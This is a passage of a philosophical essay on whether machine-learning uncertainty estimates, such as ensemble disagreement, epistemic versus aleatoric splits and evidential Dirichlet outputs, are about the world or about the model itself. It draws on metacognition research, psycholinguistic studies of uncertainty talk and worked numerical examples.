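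Langland-Hassan, in *Unwitting Self-Awareness?*, sees this reach as a problem. Basic control of movement also involves predicting and comparing, so swatting a fly or jumping rope would count as metacognitive. He thinks we would then seem to have lost sight of the original aim of understanding an organism's awareness of its own mind, though he calls the question delicate. Shea could still be right about prediction errors, but then representing one's own representations would be too common to be much of a sign of self-awareness.

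Shea, Boldt and colleagues (2014), in *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition*, do not count every process that controls another as metacognition, since a goal or a value can guide control without representing anything about cognition. Their example of one that does count closely resembles an ensemble. A group of neurons in the visual cortex represents the length of a line by its average firing rate, and the variance across the group reflects how far the neurons "agree". The variance therefore carries information about how reliable the average is. They propose that the variance is a metacognitive representation if the brain uses it to decide how much influence the average should have, but not if no process uses it.

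### Evaluating without representing

The philosopher Joëlle Proust goes further, arguing that a creature can evaluate its own thinking without representing its mental states at all. She argues in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition* (2019) that the evaluation relies on cues from the activity itself, such as how many alternatives a question brings to mind, how soon an answer starts to form and how long the process takes. These cues produce feelings of knowing or of uncertainty, which guide what the creature does next. *How does metacognition work?* adds that the creature can get these cues only by starting the activity, and that comparing them with results over time keeps the feelings reliable.

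Much of her evidence comes from young children. In a study by Balcomb and Gerken, children of about three and a half learned a set of pairs and then took a memory test in which they could skip questions. On a later test without skipping, they did better on the items they had chosen to answer than on the ones they had skipped. In a study by Paulus and colleagues, children of the same age rated their confidence on a row of five smiley faces. Their ratings were no higher for pairs they remembered than for pairs they did not, but they looked longer at the confident faces when they had remembered. Some process in these children kept track of how well they remembered before they could report it.

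Critics reply that evaluation without representation is only control. The psychologist Josef Perner, whose challenge Langland-Hassan takes up, points out that a child or monkey may skip a question only because it judges the question difficult. Difficulty depends on who is answering, just as the heat of a room depends on who is in it, but nobody counts "This room is hot" as a thought about one's own mind. Langland-Hassan applies the same point to Proust's model of the mechanism, in which one process gathers evidence for each answer and a second adjusts how much evidence is enough, based on past successes. We can describe the second process equally well as monitoring confidence or as learning how hard a question can be and still be worth answering.

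Proust defends her view by arguing that feelings of knowing do represent how the processing is going, but not the content of the thoughts involved. A listener can likewise notice that a speaker is hesitating without understanding any of the words. Langland-Hassan objects to her claim that the feelings represent properties of the neural machinery, because her model describes a computation that could run on quite different hardware. The later stage would therefore have to track the values that the earlier stage computes.

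Some of this disagreement is about words. Proust thinks that representing one's mental states as such requires concepts, including a concept of oneself, which infants and monkeys probably lack. Shea agrees that such evaluation requires no concepts of memory or truth, but still considers it more than first-order because the feeling concerns the process it regulates. Proust's own account gives her reason to accept this position. A person can feel sure that they know a name and then find that they never learned it. If the feeling was mistaken, its correctness depended on something in the person's memory, though a feeling that could not be mistaken would serve only as control.

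### One score, three uses

Suppose a car has five networks that each estimate the probability that a pedestrian is about to step into the road. For one pedestrian, they give the same five probabilities as the earlier medical ensemble, so the average is again 0.6 and the disagreement is 0.218 bits. The car's designers could use this disagreement score in at least three ways.

In the first case, the car only writes the score to a log. The score's only users are the engineers who read the log, and what explains their success depends on their purpose. An engineer looking for confusing junctions for the city to redesign succeeds if high scores coincide with confusing junctions. Another, who wants to know where the networks need more training, succeeds if high scores coincide with poor forecasts. The same log entry can serve both. Even when the second engineer reads it, the score is about the car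 only in the way that an odometer reading is. The car does not use the score, so the score is not the car's estimate of itself.

In the second, the car alerts the human driver and hands over control whenever the score exceeds 0.2, so both the car's control program and the driver use the score. Suppose a child is bouncing a ball at the curb and might run out. All five networks give 0.5, which is the best forecast anyone could make, and their disagreement is zero. The car should slow down, but handing over control would not improve the forecast. Now suppose the pedestrian is an adult in a carnival costume, whom the driver understands at a glance but the networks have never learned to recognize. The adult's behavior is less uncertain than the child's, but handing over helps more because only the driver can predict it reliably.

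The best explanation of success in the second use is therefore that the score matches the networks' reliability. If engineers installed networks that had learned about carnival costumes, a handover on the same street with the same pedestrian would no longer help. A defender of the world-directed view could answer that the score means only that the true chance of this person stepping out may be far from 0.6. As with the rat, this reply treats the forecast as a bare amount. But it has more trouble here. A wide range of possible chances is a reason to hand over only if the driver's judgment is better than the networks', so any good explanation of the handover has to compare the two.

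Shea and colleagues argue that people evolved explicit metacognition for this kind of exchange, so that two or more agents could coordinate. They cite experiments in which pairs made better joint judgments about what they saw when they could tell each other how confident they were. Each person's brain has direct access only to its own signals of reliability, so the pair can weigh them only if each person shares them. The car's alert has a similar role, except that the driver usually sends nothing back.

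In the third use, a program selects the street scenes with the highest scores, and people label them for the next round of training. The program succeeds if the networks improve faster than they would with randomly chosen scenes. This resembles Shea's case in one way, because the score leads to a revision of other representations. Unlike δ, however, the disagreement comes before any feedback and doesn't give the direction or size of a correction. Its directive content could at most be an instruction to look at that scene.

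Two explanations fit the third use equally well. High scores may mark open questions about pedestrians that a label would help to answer, or they may mark gaps in what the networks have learned. A better-trained ensemble would not need the carnival scene, but that is consistent with both explanations, just as a search for lost keys is about the keys even though someone who knew where they were would not need to search.

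Theories that derive content from use often run into this difficulty. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, describes a bird with a brain state that makes it snap at flies. During learning, the state occurred in the presence of houseflies, flies in general, prey and small dark moving specks, all of which were correlated with getting food. The bird's past success therefore does not show which of them the state represents. Buckner's solution is to consider how the animal later corrects its mistakes. On his view, a representation is about whatever it tends to track more closely over time as the animal learns from its own prediction errors.

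Buckner's proposal is meant for whole animals, but it gives a definite result for the car. New labels correct the networks' forecasts and bring them closer to how pedestrians behave, so on Buckner's theory the forecasts are about pedestrians. The labels don't correct the score in the same way. It changes when the networks change, but no part of the system checks whether a high score was followed by a large improvement and adjusts the scoring if it wasn't. On the same theory, the score lacks this kind of content until somebody adds such a check.

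On the use-based view, disconnecting one cable can change what a number is about, even though every step of its calculation stays the same. This is odd, but people accept it for flags, since a red flag means one thing on a beach and another at a racetrack. The view also makes sense of a result from Paplhám and colleagues' comparison, in which methods that ranked high for one purpose often ranked low for another. If a score had the same content whatever its use, we would expect a single standard for judging it.

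### Thinking about what is in fact oneself

Even if the score in the handover system is about the reliability of the car's own networks, it doesn't follow that the score represents them as the car's own. In Carruthers and Williams's example, a person thinks "that might be dangerous" about a bear without recognizing it as a bear. The example supports the claim that the score can be about networks without any concept of a network. But it also shows how limited that claim is, since the score can be about what is in fact the car without representing it that way.

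The score may not need to represent the car. In his essay *Thought without Representation* (1986), the philosopher John Perry imagined people who never leave the small place where they live, have no contact with anywhere else and have no name for it. When one of them says "It's raining", the others shut their windows. The remark is true only if it is raining in that place, but no part of the remark stands for the place. In Perry's terms, the thought concerns the place without being about it. These people don't need to represent where they are, because they never have to distinguish their weather from anyone else's.

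The handover program is in the same position, since it deals with only one ensemble. Its score could mean "unreliable here", and the circuitry would determine which networks the score is about. If an engineer mistakenly connected the program to a different car's ensemble, it would hand over control whenever the other car's networks disagreed. The score would then misrepresent the reliability of the forecasts that its own car acts on. But the program would not have confused one car with another, because it cannot represent either as one car among several.

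David Lewis gave a different example in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979). Two gods know every fact about their world, including that one god lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, while the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. But neither god knows which of the two he is. Lewis concluded that they lack a self-locating belief, in which a thinker ascribes a property to itself.

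A car could be in the gods' situation. If the manufacturer sent every car a bulletin stating that the networks in unit 12 fail in fog, unit 12 could store the bulletin and answer questions about it. It would then have correct information about itself, but it would still drive into fog at full speed unless something linked "unit 12" to the car doing the driving. The bulletin represents the car, but not as itself. The handover score directly affects the car's own driving, even though it doesn't represent the car.

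Lewis treated every belief as self-ascription, so that believing it is raining means ascribing to oneself the property of living in a world where it is raining. Whether the believer has that property depends on the weather, and the reference to the self only specifies the believer's position, so Lewis's account does not make every forecast self-directed in the sense that matters here.

### What use leaves out

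The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez has argued that thoughts about oneself as oneself do not require language or concepts. *Nonconceptual Self-Consciousness?* lists the three characteristics he gives for such thoughts: they refer to the thinker, and not by accident; they bear immediately on action; and they leave no room for mistaking someone else for oneself. The handover score seems to have all three, since the designers deliberately connected it to the car's own networks, it changes the driving at once, and the program cannot pick out the wrong car.

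However, the score meets the last condition only because the program does not pick out any car. A thermostat that responds to the room it hangs in would meet it for the same reason. Bermúdez offers these conditions as characteristics of thoughts that already refer to the thinker, and they are much easier to meet if a connection is enough. Use alone can therefore make a score concern the system that produces it, and perhaps be about that system. It does not make the score refer to the system as itself unless the system can also represent other things and distinguish them from itself.

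Arango-Muñoz (2014), in *Metacognitive Feelings, Self-Ascriptions and Mental Actions*, describes the additional step with two rules. The first is to try to remember when one has a feeling of knowing, and the second is to respond to the same feeling by forming the belief "I can remember". Animals and small children can follow the first rule, but the second requires concepts of mental states and of oneself. Adults can also follow either rule without the other. Someone in a hurry may believe that they are forgetting something but leave the house without checking, and people constantly use such feelings to guide their thinking without forming any belief about themselves.

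The second rule can provide self-knowledge that looking at the world cannot. Gareth Evans proposed that people can tell whether they believe there will be a third world war by considering whether there will be one. This method does not tell them whether they know the capital of Peru, because, as Jérôme Dokic observed, they can correctly answer "yes" before "Lima" or any other city comes to mind. Dokic and Arango-Muñoz think that people rely on the feeling of knowing. Langland-Hassan suggests that people can recognize their ignorance in a similar way, using a rule like "if the question is very difficult, believe that you do not know the answer". On his proposal, when animals skip hard questions, their behavior is first-order, as Perner thought, but it is also a component of self-knowledge in creatures that can take the further step of believing that they do not know.

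An ensemble's score could be such a component, but the car would have to connect it with other information about the same system, such as the bulletin about unit 12 and the car's own record in fog. The car would also have to distinguish its own reliability from the driver's and use the result in more than one way, for instance by choosing a different road tomorrow if the forecast is for fog. Displaying "I am not sure" whenever the score exceeds 0.2 would not be enough, because the word "I" would add nothing to what a warning light conveys.

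## Whether the line between epistemic and aleatoric is the line between model and world

Researchers often call aleatoric uncertainty "data uncertainty" and epistemic uncertainty "model uncertainty". These names suggest that noise belongs to the world and ignorance to the model. If so, the self-directed view would be true almost by definition, because every estimate of epistemic uncertainty would be about the model.

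Uncertainty can be "in" whoever has it, in what causes it, or in what it is about, which is partly why it is tempting to equate the line between epistemic and aleatoric with the line between model and world. Who has the uncertainty can't separate the two kinds because, as *It's all in your head* argues, even uncertainty caused by chance is somebody's uncertainty. The line between model and world would therefore have to depend on what causes the uncertainty or what it is about, and psychologists have studied whether people draw the same line for both.

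### "The probability" and "my probability"

The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1981), in *Variants of Uncertainty*, proposed that people attribute uncertainty either to the outside world (external) or to their own state of knowledge (internal). Uncertainty about a football game or a volcano seems to come from the game or the volcano, which could behave in different ways. Someone who says "I hope I spelled her name correctly" attributes the uncertainty to their own mind. Kahneman and Tversky compared this distinction to how people experience color as belonging to an object but pain as belonging to themselves.

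They suggested testing whether it sounds right to say "the probability is" or only "my probability is". People can sensibly discuss the best estimate of the probability that the regime in Saudi Arabia will change within a year, but it sounds odd to ask for a best estimate of the probability that no river is larger than the Nile.

Kahneman and Tversky pointed out that the test sometimes fails. People speak of the probability that Christopher Marlowe wrote *Hamlet*, although he either wrote it or did not, and they are not thinking of his tendency to write plays. Their explanation is that public evidence leaves some doubt about who wrote *Hamlet*, whereas the answer to the question about the Nile is publicly known, so ignorance of it can only be private. The test therefore separates shared ignorance from private ignorance as well as chance from ignorance.

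People can also be ignorant of how something outside the mind tends to behave. Suppose a thumb tack has landed twice on its point and twice on its head. Kahneman and Tversky expected most people to say that the probability of it landing on its head next time is one half, and to give a coin the same probability of landing heads, but with much more confidence. People lack knowledge of the tack, which they could gain by tossing it again.

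### Turkey's capital and Aaron's project

Ülkümen, Fox and Malle (2016), in *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*, argue that the epistemic-aleatory distinction is logically independent of the internal-external one. They give an example of each combination:

| | Internal | External |
|---|---|---|
| **Epistemic** | "I am 90% sure that the capital of Turkey is Ankara" | "I am 80% sure that Aaron will finish the project on time" |
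| **Aleatory** | "there is a 90% chance that I answered the question about Turkey's capital correctly" | "there is an 80% chance that Aaron will finish the project on time" |

A speaker who is 80% sure about Aaron may have imagined him completing each step and feel fairly confident in that scenario, while one who gives him an 80% chance may be thinking of how often he finishes on time. Kahneman and Tversky described a real case in which the two approaches gave very different results. A team writing a school textbook estimated from its plans that the first version would take between 18 months and three years. One member then recalled that most similar teams had never finished and the others had taken five to nine years.

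The sentence about having answered correctly matters most here. The speaker may be thinking of how often they are right when they feel this confident. If so, the uncertainty is about their own answers, but they treat it as a matter of chance.

"Internal" describes where people locate the source of an uncertainty, not what the uncertainty is about. The belief that Ankara is the capital is about Turkey, even if the speaker blames their own memory for the doubt. By content, only the sentence about the speaker's own answer is about the speaker, and Ülkümen and colleagues class it as aleatory.

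### How people talk about uncertainty

Ülkümen and colleagues ran six studies on whether people mark the epistemic-aleatory distinction in ordinary language. They expected people to use confidence words such as "sure" for things that someone could know, and likelihood words such as "chance" for things that seem random.

They first collected 965 statements of uncertainty published in *The New York Times* in 2008 and 2009. Speakers used likelihood words for 71% of future events but only 45% of past ones. Two coders also judged whether each uncertainty lay inside or outside the speaker. Speakers used confidence words for 62% of the internal cases and likelihood words for 73% of the external ones. This last result cannot show whether the two distinctions are independent, because the coding treated internal uncertainty as lack of knowledge and external uncertainty as inherent randomness.

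A study of 154 students separated how knowable an event seemed, how random it seemed, and whether it concerned the student's own life. Each student rated the knowability and randomness of ten events on seven-point scales. The events came from a list of twenty, half about the student's own future and half about the rest of the world. The students also chose whether "I am __% sure" or "I think there is a __% chance" sounded more natural. Each extra point of knowability made "sure" about three percentage points more likely, and each extra point of randomness made it about two percentage points less likely. Students also preferred "sure" for events in their own lives, even after the researchers controlled for these ratings.

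On average, the students rated events in their own lives as slightly more knowable and clearly less random than events elsewhere. But of the twenty events, they rated getting married by the age of 30 as the most random and next Tuesday's temperature in Los Angeles as the most knowable. In a smaller study of 40 students, those who felt more in control of their lives chose "sure" more often, but only for events in their own lives.

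Listeners notice the wording too. When 128 students matched statements to the reasoning behind them, the 105 in the main analysis gave the expected answer on an average of 7.78 out of 10 items. For example, 83% of them thought that a poker player who was "70% sure" of winning had his own skill in mind, while one who saw "a 70% chance" was thinking of everyone's skill. In another study, 374 online participants completed sentences about uncertain events. They chose more knowable events when the sentence began with a phrase like "I am 60% sure that" than when it began with a likelihood phrase.

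The wording can also change how people weigh evidence. Ülkümen and colleagues asked 299 students to estimate the probability that a friend had worn a cap the day before. The students read how strong their impression of the cap was and how often the friend wore one. Those who completed "I am __% sure" gave more weight to the impression, and those who completed "there is a __% chance" gave more weight to the frequency.

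The most direct evidence that the distinctions are independent comes from a follow-up by Fox and Ülkümen, which varied the pronoun and the type of word separately. "I am fairly certain" made people think of internal uncertainty more than "It is fairly certain" did, but not necessarily of epistemic uncertainty. Confidence words made people think of epistemic uncertainty more than likelihood words did, but not necessarily of internal uncertainty.

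Fox and Ülkümen think the "I" in "I am uncertain" mainly signals a subjective judgment, while Teigen and Løhre think it shows where the uncertainty comes from. In *"I am uncertain" vs "It is uncertain"*, Juanchich, Gourdon-Kanhukamwe and Sirota (2017) varied only the pronoun and asked 131 students in Norway to choose the more natural version for ten outcomes. The students chose "I am" 88% of the time for known facts, 64% for predictable future events and 37% for things nobody can find out. For Sweden's last football match against Denmark, 96% chose "I am uncertain", but only 38% did for the next match.

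These results partly support that idea, since people mostly said "I" when the answer was available but they did not have it. But 74% chose "It is not certain" for whether Robin Hood really lived, which, like the Marlowe case, is not a matter of chance. When Juanchich and colleagues asked 212 Americans about a dice roll, where the uncertainty is pure chance, almost half chose "I". People also tended to copy the pronoun of the person they were answering.

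The studies are about human speech and judgment, so they cannot settle what a network's uncertainty estimate is about. They show that the two distinctions overlap in ordinary language but do not coincide, which gives only limited support to the idea that they are the same.

### Four uncertainties about one classifier

Machine learning has its own version of the four combinations. Suppose a developer in Norway trains a classifier to tell from photographs whether wild mushrooms are poisonous. This table sorts the uncertainties by content:

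| | About mushrooms | About the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| **Epistemic** | Unknown labelling rule: which visible features indicate poison | Unknown accuracy: how often the classifier will be right in Japan |
| **Aleatoric** | Noisy labels: whether this mushroom is poisonous, if 30% of those that look like it are | Known error rate: whether the next answer is wrong, if 10% of answers with 90% confidence are |

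The developer can reduce the uncertainty about accuracy in Japan without changing the classifier. If it is right on 80 of 100 Japanese photographs, the estimate of its accuracy is 80%, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 percentage points. With 10,000 photographs, the standard error falls to 0.4 points. The next answer still has a 20% chance of being wrong, and more testing of the same kind would not remove that chance. The developer's uncertainty about the classifier therefore has both an epistemic and an aleatoric part.

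Uncertainty about the next answer is about the classifier, even though the answer "poisonous" is wrong exactly when the mushroom is edible. The known error rate applies to this classifier's answers, and another classifier could have a different error rate on the same mushrooms.

The table shows which combinations are possible, but not where an ensemble's score belongs. In particular, we cannot infer the accuracy in Japan from an epistemic uncertainty score. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* criticizes Kendall and Gal for linking a model's own uncertainty to measures such as classification accuracy, which require comparison with an outside source of truth.

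### When noise becomes something to learn

Whether uncertainty counts as epistemic or aleatoric also depends on the developer's choices. In a figure by Hüllermeier and Waegeman, two classes overlap when the model has only one feature of each example, so the uncertainty about some cases looks aleatoric. Adding a second feature separates the classes completely.

Suppose a mushroom classifier gets only the width of the cap, and half of all mushrooms with a cap 6 centimeters wide are poisonous. After thousands of examples, it predicts poison with probability 0.5 for these mushrooms, and its hypotheses all agree on this figure, so the entropy formula counts the whole 1 bit of uncertainty as aleatoric.

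The developer then adds the color of the gills, the thin plates under the cap. At this width, gill color determines whether a mushroom is poisonous. A new model may start with two equally probable hypotheses, that white gills mean poison or that brown gills do. For a white-gilled mushroom, it still predicts a 0.5 probability of poison, and the total uncertainty is still 1 bit. But each hypothesis now gives a probability of 0 or 1, so the average entropy is 0 and the disagreement is 1 bit. The formula counts all of the uncertainty as epistemic, and a single labelled example would remove it.

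Gruber and colleagues define aleatoric uncertainty as the variance of the outcome given the inputs, and epistemic uncertainty as everything else. Their definition gives the same result. With *x*₁ for cap width, *x*₂ for gill color, and *Y* equal to 1 for a poisonous mushroom and 0 for an edible one,

Var(*Y* | *x*₁) = E[Var(*Y* | *x*₁, *x*₂) | *x*₁] + Var(E[*Y* | *x*₁, *x*₂] | *x*₁)

For the 6-centimeter caps this is 0.25 = 0 + 0.25. The color explains all the variance that counted as noise given only the width.

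Hüllermeier and Waegeman add that extra features generally reduce aleatoric uncertainty but increase epistemic uncertainty, because a model with more inputs needs more data. They conclude that neither notion is absolute, since both depend on the inputs, the outputs, the hypothesis space and the distribution of the data. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen had already concluded in engineering that the same uncertainty can be aleatory in one model and epistemic in another.

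It is more natural to say that the uncertainty was about mushrooms both before and after gill color was added to the data. This is a serious problem for the view that aleatoric uncertainty is about the world and epistemic uncertainty is about the model. On that view, when adding gill color turned aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty, it also changed what the uncertainty was about, from mushrooms to the classifier.

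Whether more data will remove an uncertainty also depends on how the data are collected. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty that is not aleatoric would remain after any amount of data from the usual source, although one observation of another kind would remove it. For example, a million labelled photographs of mushrooms taken from above would not show which gill color means poison, but turning over one mushroom would. Two common definitions of epistemic uncertainty therefore conflict. The disagreement term counts this uncertainty as epistemic, but the definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that vanishes with more training data does not.

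Chatbots make the line even harder to draw. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-Language Model Agents*, give the example of a user who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out but doesn't name a country. The uncertainty is irreducible, and therefore aleatoric, if the conversation so far is a fixed input, but it becomes reducible, and therefore epistemic, if the chatbot can ask which country the user means. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* criticizes a method by Hou and colleagues for labeling such uncertainty aleatoric, on the grounds that it comes from the data, and then asking users to reduce it.

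### Seven quantities with two names

Some of the confusion comes from using each term for several quantities. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* finds at least seven in the standard discussions, and they depend on different things:

| Label | Quantity | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| **Aleatoric** | Entropy of the process that generates the training data | The world and how people collect the data |
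| **Aleatoric** | Entropy of the process that generates the test data | The world and the choice of test |
| **Aleatoric** | Average entropy of the separate predictions | The trained model |
| **Aleatoric** | Entropy of the prediction after unlimited data | The world, the learning method and how people collect the data |
| **Epistemic** | Fall in the prediction's entropy after unlimited data | The trained model as well as everything in the row above |
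| **Epistemic** | Entropy of the weights | The trained model |
| **Epistemic** | Disagreement term | The trained model |

Programs usually report the average entropy of the separate predictions as aleatoric uncertainty, but this figure can be the same whatever the world is like. Suppose a model starts with a uniform prior over a coin's chance of heads. Its total uncertainty about the first toss is 1 bit, made up of an average entropy of 0.721 bits and a disagreement of 0.279 bits. The true entropy of a toss is 1 bit if the coin is fair and 0 if it has two heads, but the model's average entropy is 0.721 bits in both cases because it has not seen any tosses. That figure may be an estimate of the coin's randomness, but it is a property of the model, just as the disagreement is.

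Kirchhof and colleagues collect conflicting definitions as well as conflicting quantities. Suppose a model has narrowed the probability of some outcome to either 0 or 1, with each equally likely. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between the remaining hypotheses, but close to zero if it means the number of hypotheses that remain. A third group of researchers measures it by how far the input is from the training data, so they could not determine it from the two hypotheses alone.

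Aleatoric uncertainty has the same problem. When a straight line fits curved data badly, some researchers call the resulting error aleatoric because more data will not remove it as long as the model is limited to straight lines. Others call it epistemic because fitting a curve would remove it. Calling it aleatoric puts a shortcoming of the hypothesis space on the supposed "world" side of the distinction.

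The usual estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are also hard to separate in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues report that Mucsányi and colleagues (2024) compared the two across a range of methods and found rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. The aleatoric estimates were about as good as the epistemic ones at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and the epistemic estimates were as good at predicting where human labellers disagreed. Whether a score is labelled aleatoric or epistemic is therefore a poor guide to what it measures. The correlation doesn't make the two concepts identical, since distinct quantities such as height and weight are also correlated.

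### Relative to a model but not arbitrary

A line that moves can still be a real one. A passenger's speed may be zero relative to the train and 100 kilometers per hour relative to the track, and neither figure is a matter of opinion. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* defends a precise split in this spirit. It requires three choices: a penalty for wrong predictions, a learning method, and a policy for collecting new data. With *h* for the uncertainty measure that follows from the penalty, *p*<sub>*n*</sub> for the current prediction and *p*<sub>∞</sub> for the prediction after unlimited new data,

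*h*[*p*<sub>*n*</sub>] = (*h*[*p*<sub>*n*</sub>] − E[*h*[*p*<sub>∞</sub>]]) + E[*h*[*p*<sub>∞</sub>]]

The bracket is the reducible part, and the last term is the irreducible part. The whole bit of uncertainty about what gill color means is irreducible if the developer photographs mushrooms only from above, but reducible if the developer also turns them over. Anyone who makes the same choices gets the same split, though in practice they can only estimate it.

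Kirchhof and colleagues also accept that the two terms are useful for roughly conveying a method's purpose and for choosing training examples, as long as researchers say exactly what they mean. Some noise, moreover, may not depend on the choice of model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* points out that a die roll is random only for a model that leaves out the microscopic details, whereas some theories in fundamental physics include irreducible uncertainty. On the standard understanding of quantum mechanics, for example, no further measurement of a radioactive atom would reveal when it will decay. Such noise belongs to the world in a stronger sense than the die roll's randomness does, but most of the noise in photographs and medical records is more like the die roll.

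The defense shows that the split is not arbitrary, but not that it is a split between world and model. The reducible part fits the self-directed view because it depends on how a particular system would learn, but it also fits the world-directed view because what the system would learn is a fact about mushrooms.

The best argument for the self-directed view relied on regret, the extra penalty that comes from the model's own ignorance. But regret also depends on the choice of inputs. A classifier that has only the cap width and predicts 0.5 has no regret, because no better prediction is possible from the width. If it also has the gill color and still predicts 0.5, its regret is 1 bit under the log penalty. This does not refute the argument, since a person's ignorance also depends on the evidence they have. But it means the penalty for a perfect forecast, which seemed to depend only on the world,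 depends partly on what the developer decided to measure.

Under Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's pragmatic rule, an uncertainty is epistemic if the modeler sees a way to reduce it. The rule depends on the modeler's plans, not on how the system uses its own estimate, so it doesn't support the use-based view as it may seem to. If the modeler decides to photograph gills next season, an aleatoric uncertainty becomes epistemic, but the classifier still produces the same number and uses it in the same way.

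## Evidential methods and what a probability of a probability is about

An evidential method trains a single network to output a distribution over probability distributions. One run gives both a forecast and an uncertainty about that forecast, without comparing several networks. Among common methods, this one seems the strongest candidate for letting a network represent its own ignorance, because "I do not know" is one of the network's possible outputs. But the output is a probability assigned to a probability, and it is not obvious what such a second-order probability is about.

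### Evidence for each class

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, wanted a network trained on handwritten digits to be able to answer "I do not know" when someone feeds it a picture of a cat. An ordinary classifier cannot do this. Its last step turns its outputs into probabilities that add up to 1, so it has to spread them over the ten digits. Sensoy and colleagues replaced that step with one that only stops the outputs from being negative, and they interpreted each output *e*<sub>*k*</sub> as the evidence for class *k*. With *K* classes,

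α<sub>*k*</sub> = *e*<sub>*k*</sub> + 1,  *S* = Σ α<sub>*k*</sub>,  *p̂*<sub>*k*</sub> = α<sub>*k*</sub>/*S*,  *u* = *K*/*S*

The α values define a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns a density to every possible set of *K* class probabilities. Its average is the network's forecast, *p̂*, and it becomes more concentrated around that average as *S* grows. The uncertainty is *u*.

Suppose a network sorts photographs into cats, dogs and foxes, and outputs evidence of 7, 1 and 1. The α values are then 8, 2 and 2, so *S* is 12, the class probabilities are 8/12, 2/12 and 2/12, and the uncertainty is 3/12, or 0.25. With no evidence, *S* is 3, each class has a probability of 1/3, and the uncertainty is 1. Evidence of 3 for every class also gives probabilities of 1/3, but an uncertainty of 0.25. The method can therefore distinguish balanced evidence from missing evidence, which class probabilities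 alone cannot do.

The scheme comes from the Dempster–Shafer theory of evidence, in which people can assign belief to a whole set of possibilities without dividing it among them. In the example, the beliefs in the three classes, *e*<sub>*k*</sub>/*S*, are 7/12, 1/12 and 1/12. The remaining 3/12 goes to the whole set of classes and represents "I do not know".

For each training example, the network's penalty is

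Σ<sub>*k*</sub> [(*y*<sub>*k*</sub> − *p̂*<sub>*k*</sub>)² + *p̂*<sub>*k*</sub>(1 − *p̂*<sub>*k*</sub>)/(*S* + 1)]

where *y*<sub>*k*</sub> is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The first part measures the error of the forecast. The second is the variance of the Dirichlet distribution, which shrinks as evidence accumulates. Sensoy and colleagues added a further penalty for evidence in favor of wrong classes, so that the total would shrink toward zero on examples the network cannot classify.

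They tested the method by rotating an image of the digit 1. An ordinary network confidently classified it as a 2 between about 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130. The evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply after about 50 degrees. Researchers still include the method in comparisons, though not always with the same measure of uncertainty. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025), for example, uses the standard deviation of the Dirichlet distribution.

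The network's "evidence" is the output of a function that training adjusted to lower a penalty, whereas in ordinary statistics it would be a count of observations. Someone who starts with an even spread of belief and then sees seven cats, one dog and one fox ends up with α values of exactly 8, 2 and 2. Whether the network's output behaves like such a count is an empirical and mathematical question.

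### Two coins with the same forecast

With two classes, the Dirichlet distribution is called a beta distribution. Suppose two people have different coins, and each initially considers all values of θ, their coin's chance of landing heads, equally likely. One then sees a head and a tail, and the other sees 50 heads and 50 tails.

| | One head, one tail | 50 heads, 50 tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Distribution over θ** | Beta(2,2) | Beta(51,51) |
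| **Evidential uncertainty *K*/*S*** | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| **Probability of heads on the next toss** | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **The same after one more head** | 0.6 | 0.505 |
| **Probability that the next two tosses are both heads** | 0.3 | 0.252 |

Both people make the same forecast for the next toss, but one more head moves the first person's forecast to 3/5 and the second's only to 52/103, so the difference between their distributions matters. There are at least three accounts of what these distributions are spread over.

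The simplest interpretation is that a probability of a probability is about an unknown chance. A coin, for example, has some fixed tendency to land heads, and the distribution describes what that tendency might be. This chance reading fits the world-directed view.

Another reading is that they are spread over the credence, or degree of belief, that the person would have after more evidence. Over an endless series of tosses, that credence would settle at the share of heads, so this future-credence reading gives the same numbers as the chance reading. The numbers differ for a single toss, after which the first person's credence will be either 0.4 or 0.6. That is a standard deviation of 0.1, compared with 0.22 for Beta(2,2), so the future-credence reading is incomplete until someone specifies the evidence.

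Finally, the distributions might describe the person's present credence. *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) encourages this reading by describing the network as an "analyst" who gives a subjective opinion. Although people can be unsure how strongly they believe something, both people in the example may know that their credence in heads is 0.5, and yet one distribution is much wider than the other. This reading would suit the self-directed view best, but it can't explain the difference between the coins.

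### Do we need probabilities of probabilities?

Philosophers and statisticians argued about these readings long before evidential networks existed. Leonard Savage, a founder of modern Bayesian statistics, admitted in 1954 that people feel sure of some of their probabilities and unsure of others. According to Henry Kyburg's *Higher Order Probabilities* (1987), Savage thought these feelings were useful only when a person's probabilities contradict one another and some have to change. The person can then start with the ones they feel least sure of.

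Bruno de Finetti, who rejected unknown chances, asked in the title of a 1977 paper whether probabilities of probabilities were "a real problem or a misunderstanding". On his approach, the difference between the coins has to consist in different beliefs about tosses, and the width of each distribution is reflected in beliefs about just two tosses. If the first person treated the next two tosses as independent, they would give two heads a probability of 0.25. They instead give it 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, because a first head would raise their probability of a second to 0.6. The excess of 0.05 equals the variance of Beta(2,2). For the second person, the excess is 0.0024, the variance of Beta(51,51).

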